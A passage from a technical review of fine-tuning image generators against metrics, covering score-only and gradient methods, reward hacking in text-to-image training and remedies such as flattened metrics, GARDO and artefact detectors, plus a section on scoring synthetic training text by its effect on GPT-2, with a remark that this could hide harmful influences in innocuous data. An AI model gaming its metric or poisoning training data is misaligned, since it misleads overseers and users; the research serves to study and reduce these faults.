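| DRAKES without the KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |

Training on labelled sequences means training the generator on each sequence together with its measured activity, then generating new sequences conditioned on high activity. This worked nearly as well as DRAKES, so with this many measurements, using the metric was only modestly better than using examples.

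The difference was far larger on proteins. The generator receives a three-dimensional backbone and must produce an amino acid sequence that folds into it, and the metric predicts how stable the protein will be. A sequence succeeds if one network predicts that it is stable and another predicts that it folds to within 2 ångströms of the backbone. The success rate was 34.4% for the base model, 78.6% for DRAKES, and 1.3% for training on labelled sequences. Wang and colleagues attribute the last figure to the labelled data, which cover only a few hundred backbones, too few for the generator to learn to handle new ones.

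Without the KL penalty, all of DRAKES's proteins counted as stable, but only 34.1% folded correctly. All these results are predictions, because Wang and colleagues didn't make any of the sequences in a laboratory.

### Using only the scores

Score-only methods find a direction by multiplying each score by the noise added on the way and averaging over many attempts. To see why this works, suppose that a sampling step adds fresh noise:

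x_{t−1} = m(x_t) + σ · ε

Here m(x_t) is the network's choice for the next state, before the noise. The slope of the average final score with respect to m is

average of r(x_0) · ε / σ

The reason is that raising m by a small amount δ has the same effect as raising ε by δ/σ. For normal noise, this multiplies the probability density of each value of ε by about 1 + εδ/σ, so the average score changes by about δ/σ times the average of r · ε. The calculation uses only the number the metric returns, so the metric can be a threshold, a count or a person's opinion.

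For example, suppose m = 0 and σ = 0.1, the result is the output itself, and the score r is 1 if the output exceeds 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The metric's slope is zero almost everywhere. But the output exceeds 0.1 whenever ε is above 1, which happens 16% of the time, and the average of r · ε/σ is 2.42, which equals the rate at which the chance of success grows as m rises. Averaging over noise also smooths out a chaotic simulation, provided the noise is large compared with the ripples.

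This method needs many attempts, about 580 in this example to estimate the slope to within roughly 10%. Subtracting the average score first reduces this to about 410, because failures then count against the noise that produced them instead of being ignored. Lee and colleagues also found that subtracting the average improves the estimate without requiring more attempts. Generating a real picture involves thousands of numbers and dozens of steps, with only one score for all of them.

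DDPO, which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this estimate to every step of a diffusion sampler. It then backpropagates from each m(x_t) to the weights, through one network call at a time and never through the metric. Flow-GRPO (2025) does the same for flow models, adding noise to their usual sampler because it is deterministic. It also generates a group of pictures for each prompt and measures each score relative to the group's average and spread.

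Ignoring an available gradient can be very wasteful. DDPO, which doesn't use the gradient, reached a score of 7.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor after scoring 50,000 pictures. Clark and colleagues found that their gradient method, DRaFT, raised this score more than 200 times faster. They got the DDPO figures directly from the DDPO team because the published figures came from an implementation with a bug.

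Score-only methods do particularly badly with two-step generators. These generators add noise only once, between the steps, so the estimate contains no information about the second step. Jia and colleagues also measured how much the finished picture changes when the noisy state changes, and found a stronger effect when a single step has to remove more noise. A variant of DDPO raised their generator's ImageReward from 0.781 to 0.830, far below the surrogate's 0.998.

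#### Comparing two similar pictures

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, get more out of each score. They trace Flow-GRPO's slowness to the noise in its updates, since each step moves towards or away from its own random change, and nearly half of these moves may lower the score. Their method generates two pictures from the same starting noise, with a little fresh noise along the way, so that the pictures differ in details but mostly share a layout. Let Δx be the difference between the pictures and Δr the difference between their scores. Training then pushes the velocity at every step of both paths so that the output moves along

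Δr · Δx / ‖Δx‖²

where ‖Δx‖² is the average squared difference per number. If the output were a single number, this would be Δr/Δx, the schoolbook estimate of a slope. For a picture, it always points from the worse version to the better one. Like SERF, the method applies a direction found at the finished picture to every earlier noisy state.

McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the sum of PickScore and a VLM-based score for whether the picture matches the prompt. They then used a separate benchmark, OneIG-Bench, to measure how well the pictures matched new prompts. The table shows the scores after 200 rounds of training.

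| Version | Prompt alignment |
|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.1 |
| Flow-GRPO with a better way of adding noise | 76.7 |
| Full finite-difference method | 82.1 |
| The same, with the metric's true gradient instead of Δr · Δx | 81.5 |
| The same, with the true gradient carried back through the sampler | 66.7 |

The method reached a chosen reward level 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO with 40 sampling steps, and 5 times faster than Flow-GRPO's quicker 10-step setup. About half of the gain in the table comes from adding the noise more carefully.

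The true gradient brought no improvement, although it had a 200-fold advantage on the LAION predictor. That advantage was over DDPO, a much less efficient method, and the aesthetic predictor is an unusually easy metric. A difference between two generated pictures also consists only of changes the generator can make, whereas a metric's gradient may include pixel patterns the generator can't produce. This probably makes up for some of the noise.

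Score-only training still needs a lot of pictures. Flow-GRPO used 864 per round and reached a PickScore of 23.43 after 1,000 rounds, or 864,000 pictures. SERF reached about the same PickScore on the same base model with at most 19,200. The comparison is rough because the prompts and sampling settings differed, and Flow-GRPO may have come close to its final score much earlier.

The finite-difference method is efficient enough that a person can serve as the metric. One of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of new pictures over about four hours while the model trained on the answers. The training used no reward model or previously collected judgements.

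#### Spending the attempts where they matter

Score-only methods now do very well on metrics that have no gradient, such as GenEval, which marks each picture only as right or wrong. In April 2026, Lee and colleagues reported a GenEval score of 0.97 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on GenEval itself. Gradient methods reached GenEval scores around 0.7 after training on preference models instead. The difference shows how much one can gain by training on the intended metric rather than a differentiable substitute, but it doesn't show which kind of method is better.

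Lee and colleagues started from TempFlow-GRPO, a descendant of Flow-GRPO that splits the sampling path at a chosen step. It adds different noise to several copies of the same noisy state and finishes each copy without further noise, so any difference in score must come from that step. TempFlow-GRPO makes the same number of copies at every step, but Lee and colleagues made more at early steps when training for GenEval, which depends mostly on content and layout.

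They estimate that this cut training compute to a fifth. The saving is approximate because they read the older method's results off a published graph instead of rerunning it. For the LAION aesthetic predictor, they moved copies towards the later steps, where the estimates are noisier, but dropped the noisiest step.

### Scoring a text by what it teaches another model

Sometimes the metric has a gradient that reaches the generated text but can't pass back into the model that wrote it. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, study an extreme case in which a language model writes training texts and the metric measures a property of a second language model trained on them. One could train the second model on a whole set of texts and give the set one score, but they estimate that this could take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary reinforcement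 learning.

Their method, Dataset Policy Gradients, gives every text its own score. In the main experiment, one round works as follows:

1. The generator, Llama 3.2 Instruct, rephrases a batch of Wikipedia articles.
2. A fresh copy of the second model, GPT-2, trains on the results. The loss for text i carries a weight w_i, and every weight is 1, so this is ordinary training.
3. A differentiable metric Φ scores the trained copy.
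4. Backpropagation through the whole training run gives ∂Φ/∂w_i, which is how much the metric would rise if text i counted slightly more.
5. Each text receives this slope as its score, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write texts like the high-scoring ones.

Step 4 works because a text's weight in the loss is a continuous number, even though the text itself consists of discrete words. Suppose training takes a single step of plain gradient descent, and the metric rises by 5 for each unit of a certain GPT-2 parameter. A text that moves this parameter up by 0.002 scores 0.002 × 5 = 0.010, and one that moves it down by 0.001 scores −0.001 × 5 = −0.005.

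Thrush and colleagues used this to draw a QR code inside GPT-2. They matched each weight in a 21 by 21 block of its output layer to one square of the code. The metric is higher when weights for squares of one colour rise during training and weights for squares of the other colour fall. In each round, GPT-2 trained on 98,304 rephrased articles in 96 steps of 1,024. After 200 rounds, ordinary training on the generator's texts changed the weights so that a plot of the rises and falls formed a QR code that a phone could scan. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

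Thrush and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with a six-by-seven-pixel picture of the number 67. The rephrased articles still read like normal rephrasings. Only the version that backpropagated through all 96 training steps with Adam, a common training algorithm, drew the number perfectly, and it needed a second attempt with different articles. Plain gradient descent failed. The researchers point out that someone could use the same technique to hide harmful influences in harmless-looking training data.

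In another experiment, the metric was how well a second Llama model predicted more than two thousand German passages. The generator began to rephrase the English articles in German, though its instructions never mentioned translation. The same happened with Spanish, French and Italian. Using a language classifier's probability directly as the score didn't reliably work. When the metric was based on a random 32-character code, the generator learned to write out the code, which was part of the metric but had never appeared in the generator's prompts or earlier texts.

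## How models game a metric, and what reduces it

Metric gaming, which papers call reward hacking or overoptimisation, means raising the score without producing what the user wanted the metric to measure. It happens because training on a metric favours anything that raises the score. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a metric is open to gaming if a model that maximises it can do worse on the true goal than the base model did. Nobody can compute the true goal for pictures, so researchers instead check whether other metrics fall, the outputs become alike, or people dislike the results.

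### Small changes that add up

A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 values. Suppose the metric's slope with respect to these values has an average size of 0.001, ignoring sign. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file records, in whichever direction raises the score would add 786,432 × 0.001/255, or about 3.1, as long as the slopes stay the same along the way. Nobody would see the change, but it could raise a picture's score from mediocre to outstanding on the LAION predictor's scale of 1 to 10.

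Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the slopes are equally large, random changes typically move the score up or down by about 0.0035, roughly 900 times less than 3.1. Random search would practically never find the change that adds 3.1, but the gradient gives the right direction for every value at once.

A generator uses the same weights for every picture, so it can't set each pixel freely, but it can learn a faint texture or colour shift that raises the score of most pictures. Gal and colleagues rejected the plain CLIP score in *StyleGAN-NADA* because of tiny pixel changes of this kind.

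Models can game a metric without its gradient. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that builds pictures from discrete tokens, using only the metrics' scores, not their gradients. They found gaming with every metric they tried. They cite an earlier conjecture that gradient methods are more prone to gaming, but their experiments don't compare gradient methods with score-only ones. A gradient at least speeds up gaming, since it raises the score with far fewer pictures.

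### What gamed pictures look like

When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on the LAION predictor with 45 animal names as prompts, the pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. Their objective had no penalty for moving away from the base model, so nothing in it discouraged this. They tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the metric's network during training, but it did not prevent the collapse even at a rate of 95%.

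A model can also apply a learned style to prompts that call for something else. The model that Clark and colleagues trained on three metrics at once, for example, added unwanted detail, presumably because the people whose choices trained the preference models preferred detailed pictures on average.

The metric can also respond to the wrong feature, as when the classifier accepted mice as cats because of their fur. The mismatch was deliberate in that experiment, but the same classifier would be a poor metric for someone who wanted to generate cats.

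Hong and colleagues compared the faults that different metrics produce. They trained separate copies of Janus-Pro on HPSv2, on the object detector Grounding DINO, and on a vision-language model (ORM) fine-tuned to check whether a picture matches its prompt. Training on HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Training on the detector or ORM led to simple, less varied and less realistic scenes with the object in the middle. Each model improved mainly on metrics similar to its own, and training on the detector lowered the scores for human preference and aesthetic quality. With HPSv2, even the HPSv2 score collapsed soon after about 1,200 training steps.

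Some faults appeared with every metric. Tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, people had extra limbs, and in one picture a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the metrics reliably lowers the score for such errors, so training does not reliably remove them.

### Steep places in the metric

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, blame places where the metric is very steep, so that a small change to the picture changes the score a lot. They measure steepness, or sharpness, by moving the picture a short distance ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

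sharpness = r(x) − r(x − ρ · g/‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the picture. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked the sharpness alongside two held-out metrics. The sharper HPSv2 was at the generated pictures, the lower the pictures scored on PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67).

This is weak evidence that sharpness causes gaming. Any two quantities that drift steadily during the same training run will correlate, even if a third factor drives both. A better test is to reduce the sharpness and see whether the pictures improve.

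Kim and Sim do this with a flattened metric, which replaces a picture's score with the lowest score nearby. A high score that holds only on a narrow spike then counts for little, while a broad hill keeps most of its height. Finding the true lowest score would take too long, so they take one step towards it, both in the picture and in the generator's weights:

maximise r(x_0(θ + ε) + δ)

Here δ is a small change to the finished picture and ε is a small change to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the score. The method works with any metric that has a gradient, without retraining the metric. It computes one gradient to find these changes and another to update the weights, which roughly doubles the computation in the backward pass.

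The table shows their results with four gradient methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv2.1 was the training metric and PickScore was held out. The base model scored 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore.

| Method | HPSv2.1, plain | HPSv2.1, flattened | PickScore, plain | PickScore, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
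| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

Flattening raised the held-out score every time, but it also raised the training score, so part of the gain on PickScore may come from more effective training. The largest improvements are also over weak baselines. DRaFT-LV scored far below ReFL here, whereas Clark and colleagues found it slightly better than ReFL.

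The clearest sign that flattening reduces gaming comes from ReFL. In a separate comparison, flattening lowered ReFL's FID, measured against the base model's pictures, from 76 to 49. With flattening, ReFL therefore gained more while changing the model less. DRTune's FID rose slightly, from 89 to 93.

The shift may also be too small to flatten any but extremely narrow spikes. Kim and Sim got the best results with ρ = 0.01. If this is the total length of the change, as their formula implies, each value in a 512 by 512 picture moves by only about 0.00001, some 350 times less than 1/255. Yet the shift seems to help. With DRaFT-LV, shifting the picture alone raised PickScore from 20.67 to 20.82, while shifting the weights alone raised it to 20.78, although shifting the weights raised the training score more. Shifting both the picture and the weights helped most.

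### One target for every prompt

The highest score a good picture can reach depends on the prompt. For example, a beauty metric will probably never score a car park as highly as a sunset. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that gaming arises because training ignores this difference between prompts. According to the paper, earlier methods minimise a loss C − r(x) with the same constant C for every prompt, which pushes the pictures for some prompts towards a score that no good picture can reach.

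The constant C can't be the cause, because the gradient of C − r(x) doesn't depend on it. But training on this loss keeps pushing the score up, however good the pictures already are. Once the pictures for a prompt are as good as they can be, the model can only raise their score by gaming the metric.

Ba and colleagues train the model towards scores that the base model has already reached, instead of pushing scores up without limit. Before training, they generate 50 pictures per prompt and score them on several metrics. They keep the Pareto frontier, the pictures that no other picture matches or beats on every metric. During training, they use optimal transport to pair new pictures with frontier pictures so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible.

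For example, suppose there are two metrics and the frontier pictures score (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.6). Two new pictures score (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5). Pairing them with the frontier pictures in this order gives a total squared distance of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The opposite pairing gives 0.25, so training uses the first, which is smaller. The push on each picture shrinks as its scores approach their target.

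The full method also uses GPT-4o to detect early signs of gaming. If one metric seems to be causing it, training drops that metric and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In a test on 200 pictures, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. After removing the weak metrics, the method uses the current model's best pictures as new targets, so the scores can rise beyond the original frontier.

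Ba and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four metrics: CLIP, HPSv2 and two newer preference models, ICT and HP. They counted how often a picture scored higher than the base model's on all four metrics. If the four comparisons were independent coin tosses, this would happen 6.25% of the time.

| Training | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 13.73% | 4.11% |
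| Best weighted sum of the four metrics | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Targets for each prompt, metrics combined | 13.66% | 3.49% |
| Targets for each prompt, one for each metric | 10.78% | 6.68% |
| Full method | 17.10% | 2.39% |

Giving each prompt its own targets made almost no difference when the metrics were combined and made things worse when they were separate. This suggests that a shared target is not the main cause of gaming. The improvement seems to come from the pairing, the removal of weak metrics and the updated targets.

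The choice of metric also matters. On two collections of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred picture 60% of the time, HPSv2 73%, and ICT and HP 88% each. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered HPSv2 by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Training on HP alone did about as well as the best weighted sum of all four. However, ICT and one of the two collections come from earlier work by the same group, so the comparison may favour that group's metrics.

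Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the full method to the best weighted sum in 80% of comparisons, and to training on HP alone in 61%. Preparing the targets took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

### The same metric at every step

Reinforcement learning usually gives every sampling step the same score, based on the finished picture. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that this encourages shortcuts, because the steps do different jobs. Early in sampling, the finished picture is hard to predict from the noisy state. Late in sampling, only details can still change, so pushing the score higher mostly exaggerates the details the metric favours.

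Their method, SGPO, divides sampling into three stages. It finds the boundaries by tracking how much noise is left and how quickly the one-step estimate's CLIP match with the prompt is changing. Each stage has its own objective:

- Early steps earn a higher score for moving away from the starting noise.
- Middle steps receive the real metric, plus a bonus for large changes to the one-step estimate that improve its match with the prompt.
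- Late steps lose score for differing from the picture the base model would have made.

Yan and colleagues trained several reinforcement learning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 until the LAION score was about 6.0, then compared them on other metrics. DDPO's PickScore fell from the base model's 21.29 to 20.99, while SGPO's rose to 21.56. SGPO had a much lower FID than DDPO, 49 against 95. But its lead over B2-DiffuRL, another recent method, was small on several measures, and B2-DiffuRL had an FID of 53. SGPO's pictures still got somewhat worse when training pushed the LAION score above about 7.

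Another experiment casts doubt on how much the stages matter. With PickScore as the training metric, ordinary training gave a LAION score of 5.31 and SGPO gave 5.81. A version that added a fixed exploration bonus at every stage scored 5.67, achieving nearly three-quarters of SGPO's improvement. The stages helped more on other measures, including how well the picture matched the prompt.

DRaFT-LV applies the metric only at the last sampling step, yet Clark and colleagues still had to look for ways to stop it from overfitting. This suggests that gaming doesn't require using the metric at every step, but it fits the narrower claim that late steps are risky.

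Steepness, unreachable scores and badly timed training could all contribute to gaming, and none of these experiments rules out the others. The experiments also rely mainly on metrics to judge which pictures are better, and PickScore and HPSv2 may share some faults because both start from the same kind of CLIP network.

### Staying closer to the base model

Some remedies work regardless of the cause because they limit how far training can change the model. Clark and colleagues compared three by training on HPSv2 and checking results on PickScore: scaling down the LoRA weights after training, using a checkpoint from earlier in the run (early stopping), and adding a KL penalty.

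LoRA scaling worked best because it kept more of the PickScore for a given HPSv2 score. It is also the easiest to use, since one training run provides every strength and the user can choose one by looking at the pictures. Early stopping also needs only one run, but each KL strength needs a new run. The comparison may understate how well KL penalties work, because Clark and colleagues computed the penalty only at the last sampling step.

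A stronger KL penalty also holds back changes that the user wants. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, therefore applies the penalty only to pictures with suspicious scores. It compares the training metric with two others, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. For each metric, it calculates the share of the other pictures in the batch that a picture beats. If a picture beats 95% on the training metric but only 40% and 30% on the other two, which average 35%, its suspicion score is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. GARDO applies the penalty to roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest suspicion scores.

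GARDO also replaces the base model in the penalty with the current model from time to time. As with repeated tilting, this weakens the overall penalty and lets the model move further from where it started.

He et al. tested GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a metric for whether the picture contains the requested text, spelled correctly. A model can game this metric by writing legible words on a blurred, noisy picture. They held out HPSv3, a newer version of the preference model.

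| Training, 600 steps | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO rendered text almost as accurately as the model trained without a penalty and kept the base model's picture quality. After 1,400 steps, its text accuracy was 0.96, but its HPSv3 score had slipped to 9.51, so GARDO reduced metric gaming but did not eliminate it. When the training metric was GenEval, GARDO matched the unpenalised model's 0.95 and scored 9.27 on HPSv3, compared with 6.73 for the unpenalised model. A uniform KL penalty gave a higher HPSv3 score of 10.17 but reached only 0.81 on GenEval.

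A strong penalty can limit how well a model generalises beyond its training prompts. He et al. trained models on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested them on prompts for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, the model trained with a strong uniform penalty 9%, the one trained without a penalty 28%, and the one trained with GARDO 38%.

GARDO needs two extra metrics that work for the type of output and fail in different ways from the training metric. The GARDO paper also reports gains on the LAION predictor and ImageReward, but these are less convincing than the HPSv3 results because GARDO uses the first two metrics to decide which pictures to penalise.

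He et al. found another source of gaming in Flow-GRPO, which divides the score differences within a group of pictures by the group's spread. Scores of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902 then become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, as do scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Training therefore gives the differences in both groups equal weight, although those in the first are probably noise. Leaving out the division helped slightly, raising HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 while lowering text accuracy by only 0.01.

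### Keeping the pictures varied

A metric that scores one picture at a time can't detect a collapse in variety. If a model makes the same excellent picture for every starting noise, each copy gets an excellent score. Methods that reach similar scores also lose different amounts of variety. In the SERF comparison, diversity ranged from 0.059 to 0.102 at nearly equal PickScores.

GARDO handles this with a bonus for unusual pictures. It uses features from a vision network to measure how far each picture is from its nearest neighbour among the pictures for the same prompt. It then multiplies the training signal by this distance, but only for pictures with above-average scores, so that bad pictures are not rewarded for being unusual. On GenEval, the bonus raised diversity from 20.0 to 25.0, above the base model's 21.8.

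The distribution-based regularisation of Passaro and colleagues adds a bonus derived from a distance between the customised model's outputs and the base model's. In its simplest version, the bonus for a picture x is

average distance from x to the customised model's pictures − average distance from x to the base model's pictures

The first term pushes the pictures apart and the second keeps them near the base model's range. Suppose outputs are single numbers, the base model produces 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the customised model now produces only 2. Another output of 2 gets a bonus of 0 − 1 = −1. An output of 0 gets 2 − 1 = +1, so training brings back outputs the model has lost. An output of 4 is just as far from 2, but its bonus is 2 − 3 = −1 because 4 is outside the base model's range.

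For pictures, the method measures these distances between the compressed codes and needs only eight of the base model's pictures per prompt. Other versions use a Fréchet distance or DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two pictures look. The DreamSim version only pushes pictures apart.

Passaro and colleagues tested whether this does more than a well-chosen KL penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with reinforcement learning and compared the models when each first scored 0.96. With the KL penalty alone, the models reached that score in all three runs at only one of the four penalty strengths tried.

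| Training | Diversity | FID from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | – |
| KL penalty alone | 0.174 | 120 |
| With the distance between codes | 0.196 | 111 |
| With the Fréchet distance | 0.193 | 112 |
| With DreamSim | 0.225 | 114 |

Even the most varied of the customised models lost a quarter of the base model's diversity. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that gets the objects right no longer has the variety that came from mistakes. The bonus adds 3–9% to the time per training step, and at the same KL strength, reaching 0.95 took about 40–60% longer with it. Two of the three versions also preserve the base model's biases, because they pull the outputs back towards the base model's.

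### Faults that the metrics miss

Combining several metrics helps when they have different weaknesses. If one metric scores oversaturated pictures high and another scores them low, a model trained on the sum gains less from oversaturation. But the sum does not penalise a fault that none of the metrics measures. Hong and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together and got steadier improvements than with either alone, but the colours were still too strong and the distorted objects remained.

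To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artefacts such as a deformed object. They then checked which picture each metric preferred:

| Metric | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
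| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2 did barely better than chance, and the LAION predictor did worse. The detector and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score, because a deformed chair still counts as a chair. A weighted combination of these two scores can't penalise a fault that changes neither of them, whatever the weights.

The last row is Hong and colleagues' remedy. ArtifactReward prompts a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with a question about whether the picture contains artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic search chooses the wording of the question. The search starts from a simple question, uses a language model to suggest better wordings based on pictures that got the wrong answer, and keeps those that work best. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and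 blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects. The search needs only about 200 labelled pictures. If those pictures overlap with the 202 pairs, the result in the table is too optimistic.

Adding ArtifactReward to the training metric made the pictures more realistic. The table shows results for the larger version of Janus-Pro, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training metric | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Consistency with the prompt |
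|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.416 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.426 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.478 |
| All three | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.478 |

Training on HPSv2 alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. Adding Grounding DINO raised realism above its original level, so ensembles help, but adding ArtifactReward raised it much further. ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetic score, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. On the smaller version of Janus-Pro, HPSv2 alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, so the same metric can improve realism in a weak model and reduce it in a better one.

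ArtifactReward is also a metric, and it still scores the flawed picture higher in about one pair in five. With enough training, a generator could presumably learn to produce the artefacts that ArtifactReward misses.

### Checking with other metrics and with people

A held-out metric takes little compute and often reveals gaming early, but a gap between it and the training metric isn't always gaming. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.2695 to 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Training on HPSv2 with a different collection of prompts kept 78% of that gain. The improvement therefore carried over much better to new prompts than to a new metric, partly because the two preference models were trained on different people's preferences.

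A useful held-out metric should fail in different ways from the training metric. For a model trained on HPSv2, for example, PickScore is a weak check, but an object detector would reveal missing objects and a diversity measure would reveal mode collapse. Repeatedly adjusting the training to improve a held-out metric is, in effect, training on it, so the final check then needs a new metric.

People can notice faults that no available metric measures, but studies with people are slow and usually small. Kim and Sim had 17 raters and describe the result only as supporting evidence. Raters also usually see just one picture from each model, side by side, so a model that always produces the same attractive picture can win every comparison. To notice the repetition, raters would have to see several pictures from each model for the same prompt.

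## What a metric can replace and what still needs examples

Few experiments teach the same concept both by examples and by a metric. One that does starts every method from the same single picture.

### One style image, used in two ways

In their painting-style experiment, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to minimise

w_s · ‖G(x) − G_style‖² + w_c · ‖F(x) − F(x_before)‖²

G_style is the reference picture's Gram matrix, F stands for features from the image-recognition network VGG, and x_before is the picture the original model makes from the same prompt and starting noise. The first term is the style loss. The second, the content loss, penalises changes to what the picture shows, so that the model can still draw many different things. The weights w_s and w_c balance the two terms.

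Pan and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture, making eight passes over 100 generated pictures, ten for each of ten prompts. For comparison, they trained DreamBooth and Textual Inversion on the style image itself with the usual denoising loss. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the finished pictures and their prompts.

| Prompt | Style metric (AdjointDPM) | DreamBooth | Textual Inversion |
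|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 27.34 | 21.98 | 24.44 |
| Clock | 30.00 | 28.23 | 26.74 |
| House | 29.03 | 25.40 | 25.91 |
| Cat | 26.83 | 25.90 | 22.30 |
| Apples | 28.59 | 28.10 | 24.06 |

Training with the metric gives the best score in every row of the table, but a model that ignored the style image and drew an ordinary airplane would probably score very well too. Pan and colleagues report no scores for style or for the base model. The content loss also makes the pictures more like ones that already match their prompts, and all five prompts in the table were among the ten used in training. Sample pictures are the only evidence that the style carries over to new subjects.

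DreamBooth and Textual Inversion were also at a disadvantage in this comparison. Each had one training image instead of the usual three to five, and the training tied that image to flowers, because DreamBooth learned it under the prompt "bengiles flowers" and Textual Inversion started from the word "flowers". In some of their outputs, the main object vanished and the style filled the whole picture.

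With a single picture, the denoising loss can't separate the brushwork from the flowers, since both help to reconstruct the image. The Gram matrix separates them in advance because it discards the positions of things. The metric therefore made the single example more useful but did not replace it.

### An image editor trained without edited images

The doctoral thesis *Customizing Generative Image Models* (Kumari, 2026) moves from customisation with a few photographs, to large synthetic datasets, and then to training on feedback from pretrained vision networks.

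In the first experiment, such feedback reduces the number of examples needed. A GAN trains its generator against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. Kumari adds three more discriminators, each a small trainable network on top of a frozen one, such as CLIP or DINO (a network that learned visual features from unlabelled images). With 1,000 cat pictures, the method reached an FID of 12.2, slightly better than the 13.3 the standard method reached with 10,000. For faces and churches, 1,000 pictures with the extra discriminators did better than 2,000 without them but worse than 10,000. The discriminators still need real pictures of the target, and Kumari reports weaker results when there are very few.

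In the second experiment, the image editor learns from a VLM's answers to yes-or-no questions. Kumari and colleagues first published this method in 2025. An editor normally learns from pairs of images, a photograph and its edited version. Such pairs are scarce, so researchers often synthesise them, and the editor can inherit faults in the synthetic pairs. The 2025 method needs only photographs and instructions as training data. A second VLM looked at each photograph and wrote the instructions, which covered ten kinds of edit, such as removing an object or changing the background.

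Without the edited picture there is no x_0 to mix with noise, so ordinary diffusion training can't start. Kumari's procedure makes its own:

1. In a warm-up phase, train the generator to reproduce the photograph it receives, so that it learns to use this input.
2. Give it a photograph and an instruction, and make a provisional edited picture from pure noise in one step.
3. In most updates, mix this picture with fresh noise at one of three fixed levels and run the generator again to get a cleaner one.
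4. Ask the VLM whether the edit has happened and whether the rest is unchanged, and backpropagate from its answers.
5. Add a second gradient that keeps the pictures close to what the original text-to-image model would draw from a caption of the edited scene.

The finished editor samples in four steps. This suits the metric because VLMs give unreliable answers about blurred or noisy images, and a few-step generator produces clear images early in sampling.

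The comparison below uses GEdit-Bench, a collection of real users' editing requests, and GPT-4o scores the results out of 10. The three other models were trained on paired examples.

| Editor | Parameters | Four steps | Full sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumari's editor | 2 billion | 6.10 | – |
| FLUX.1-Kontext | 12 billion | 5.04 | 5.65 |
| Step1X-Edit | 12 billion | 6.01 | 6.79 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 20 billion | 6.06 | 7.36 |

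The four-step comparison favours Kumari's editor because the other three models were not designed to run in so few steps. With full sampling, two of them score higher than Kumari's editor, though they are six and ten times as large. Even at four steps, Qwen-Image-Edit followed instructions better (6.82 against 6.16) and scored lower only on image quality.

Keeping the generator fixed gives a fairer test of what the pairs contribute. Training it on a set of pairs gave a score of 3.64. Further training raised this to 4.19 with reinforcement learning on the VLM's scores, and to 6.06 with Kumari's gradient training. Gradient training without any pairs reached 6.10, so adding pairs to it didn't raise the score, though it slightly improved how well the unedited parts lined up with the original. Kumari suspects that these pairs were of limited quality, and better ones might have helped more.

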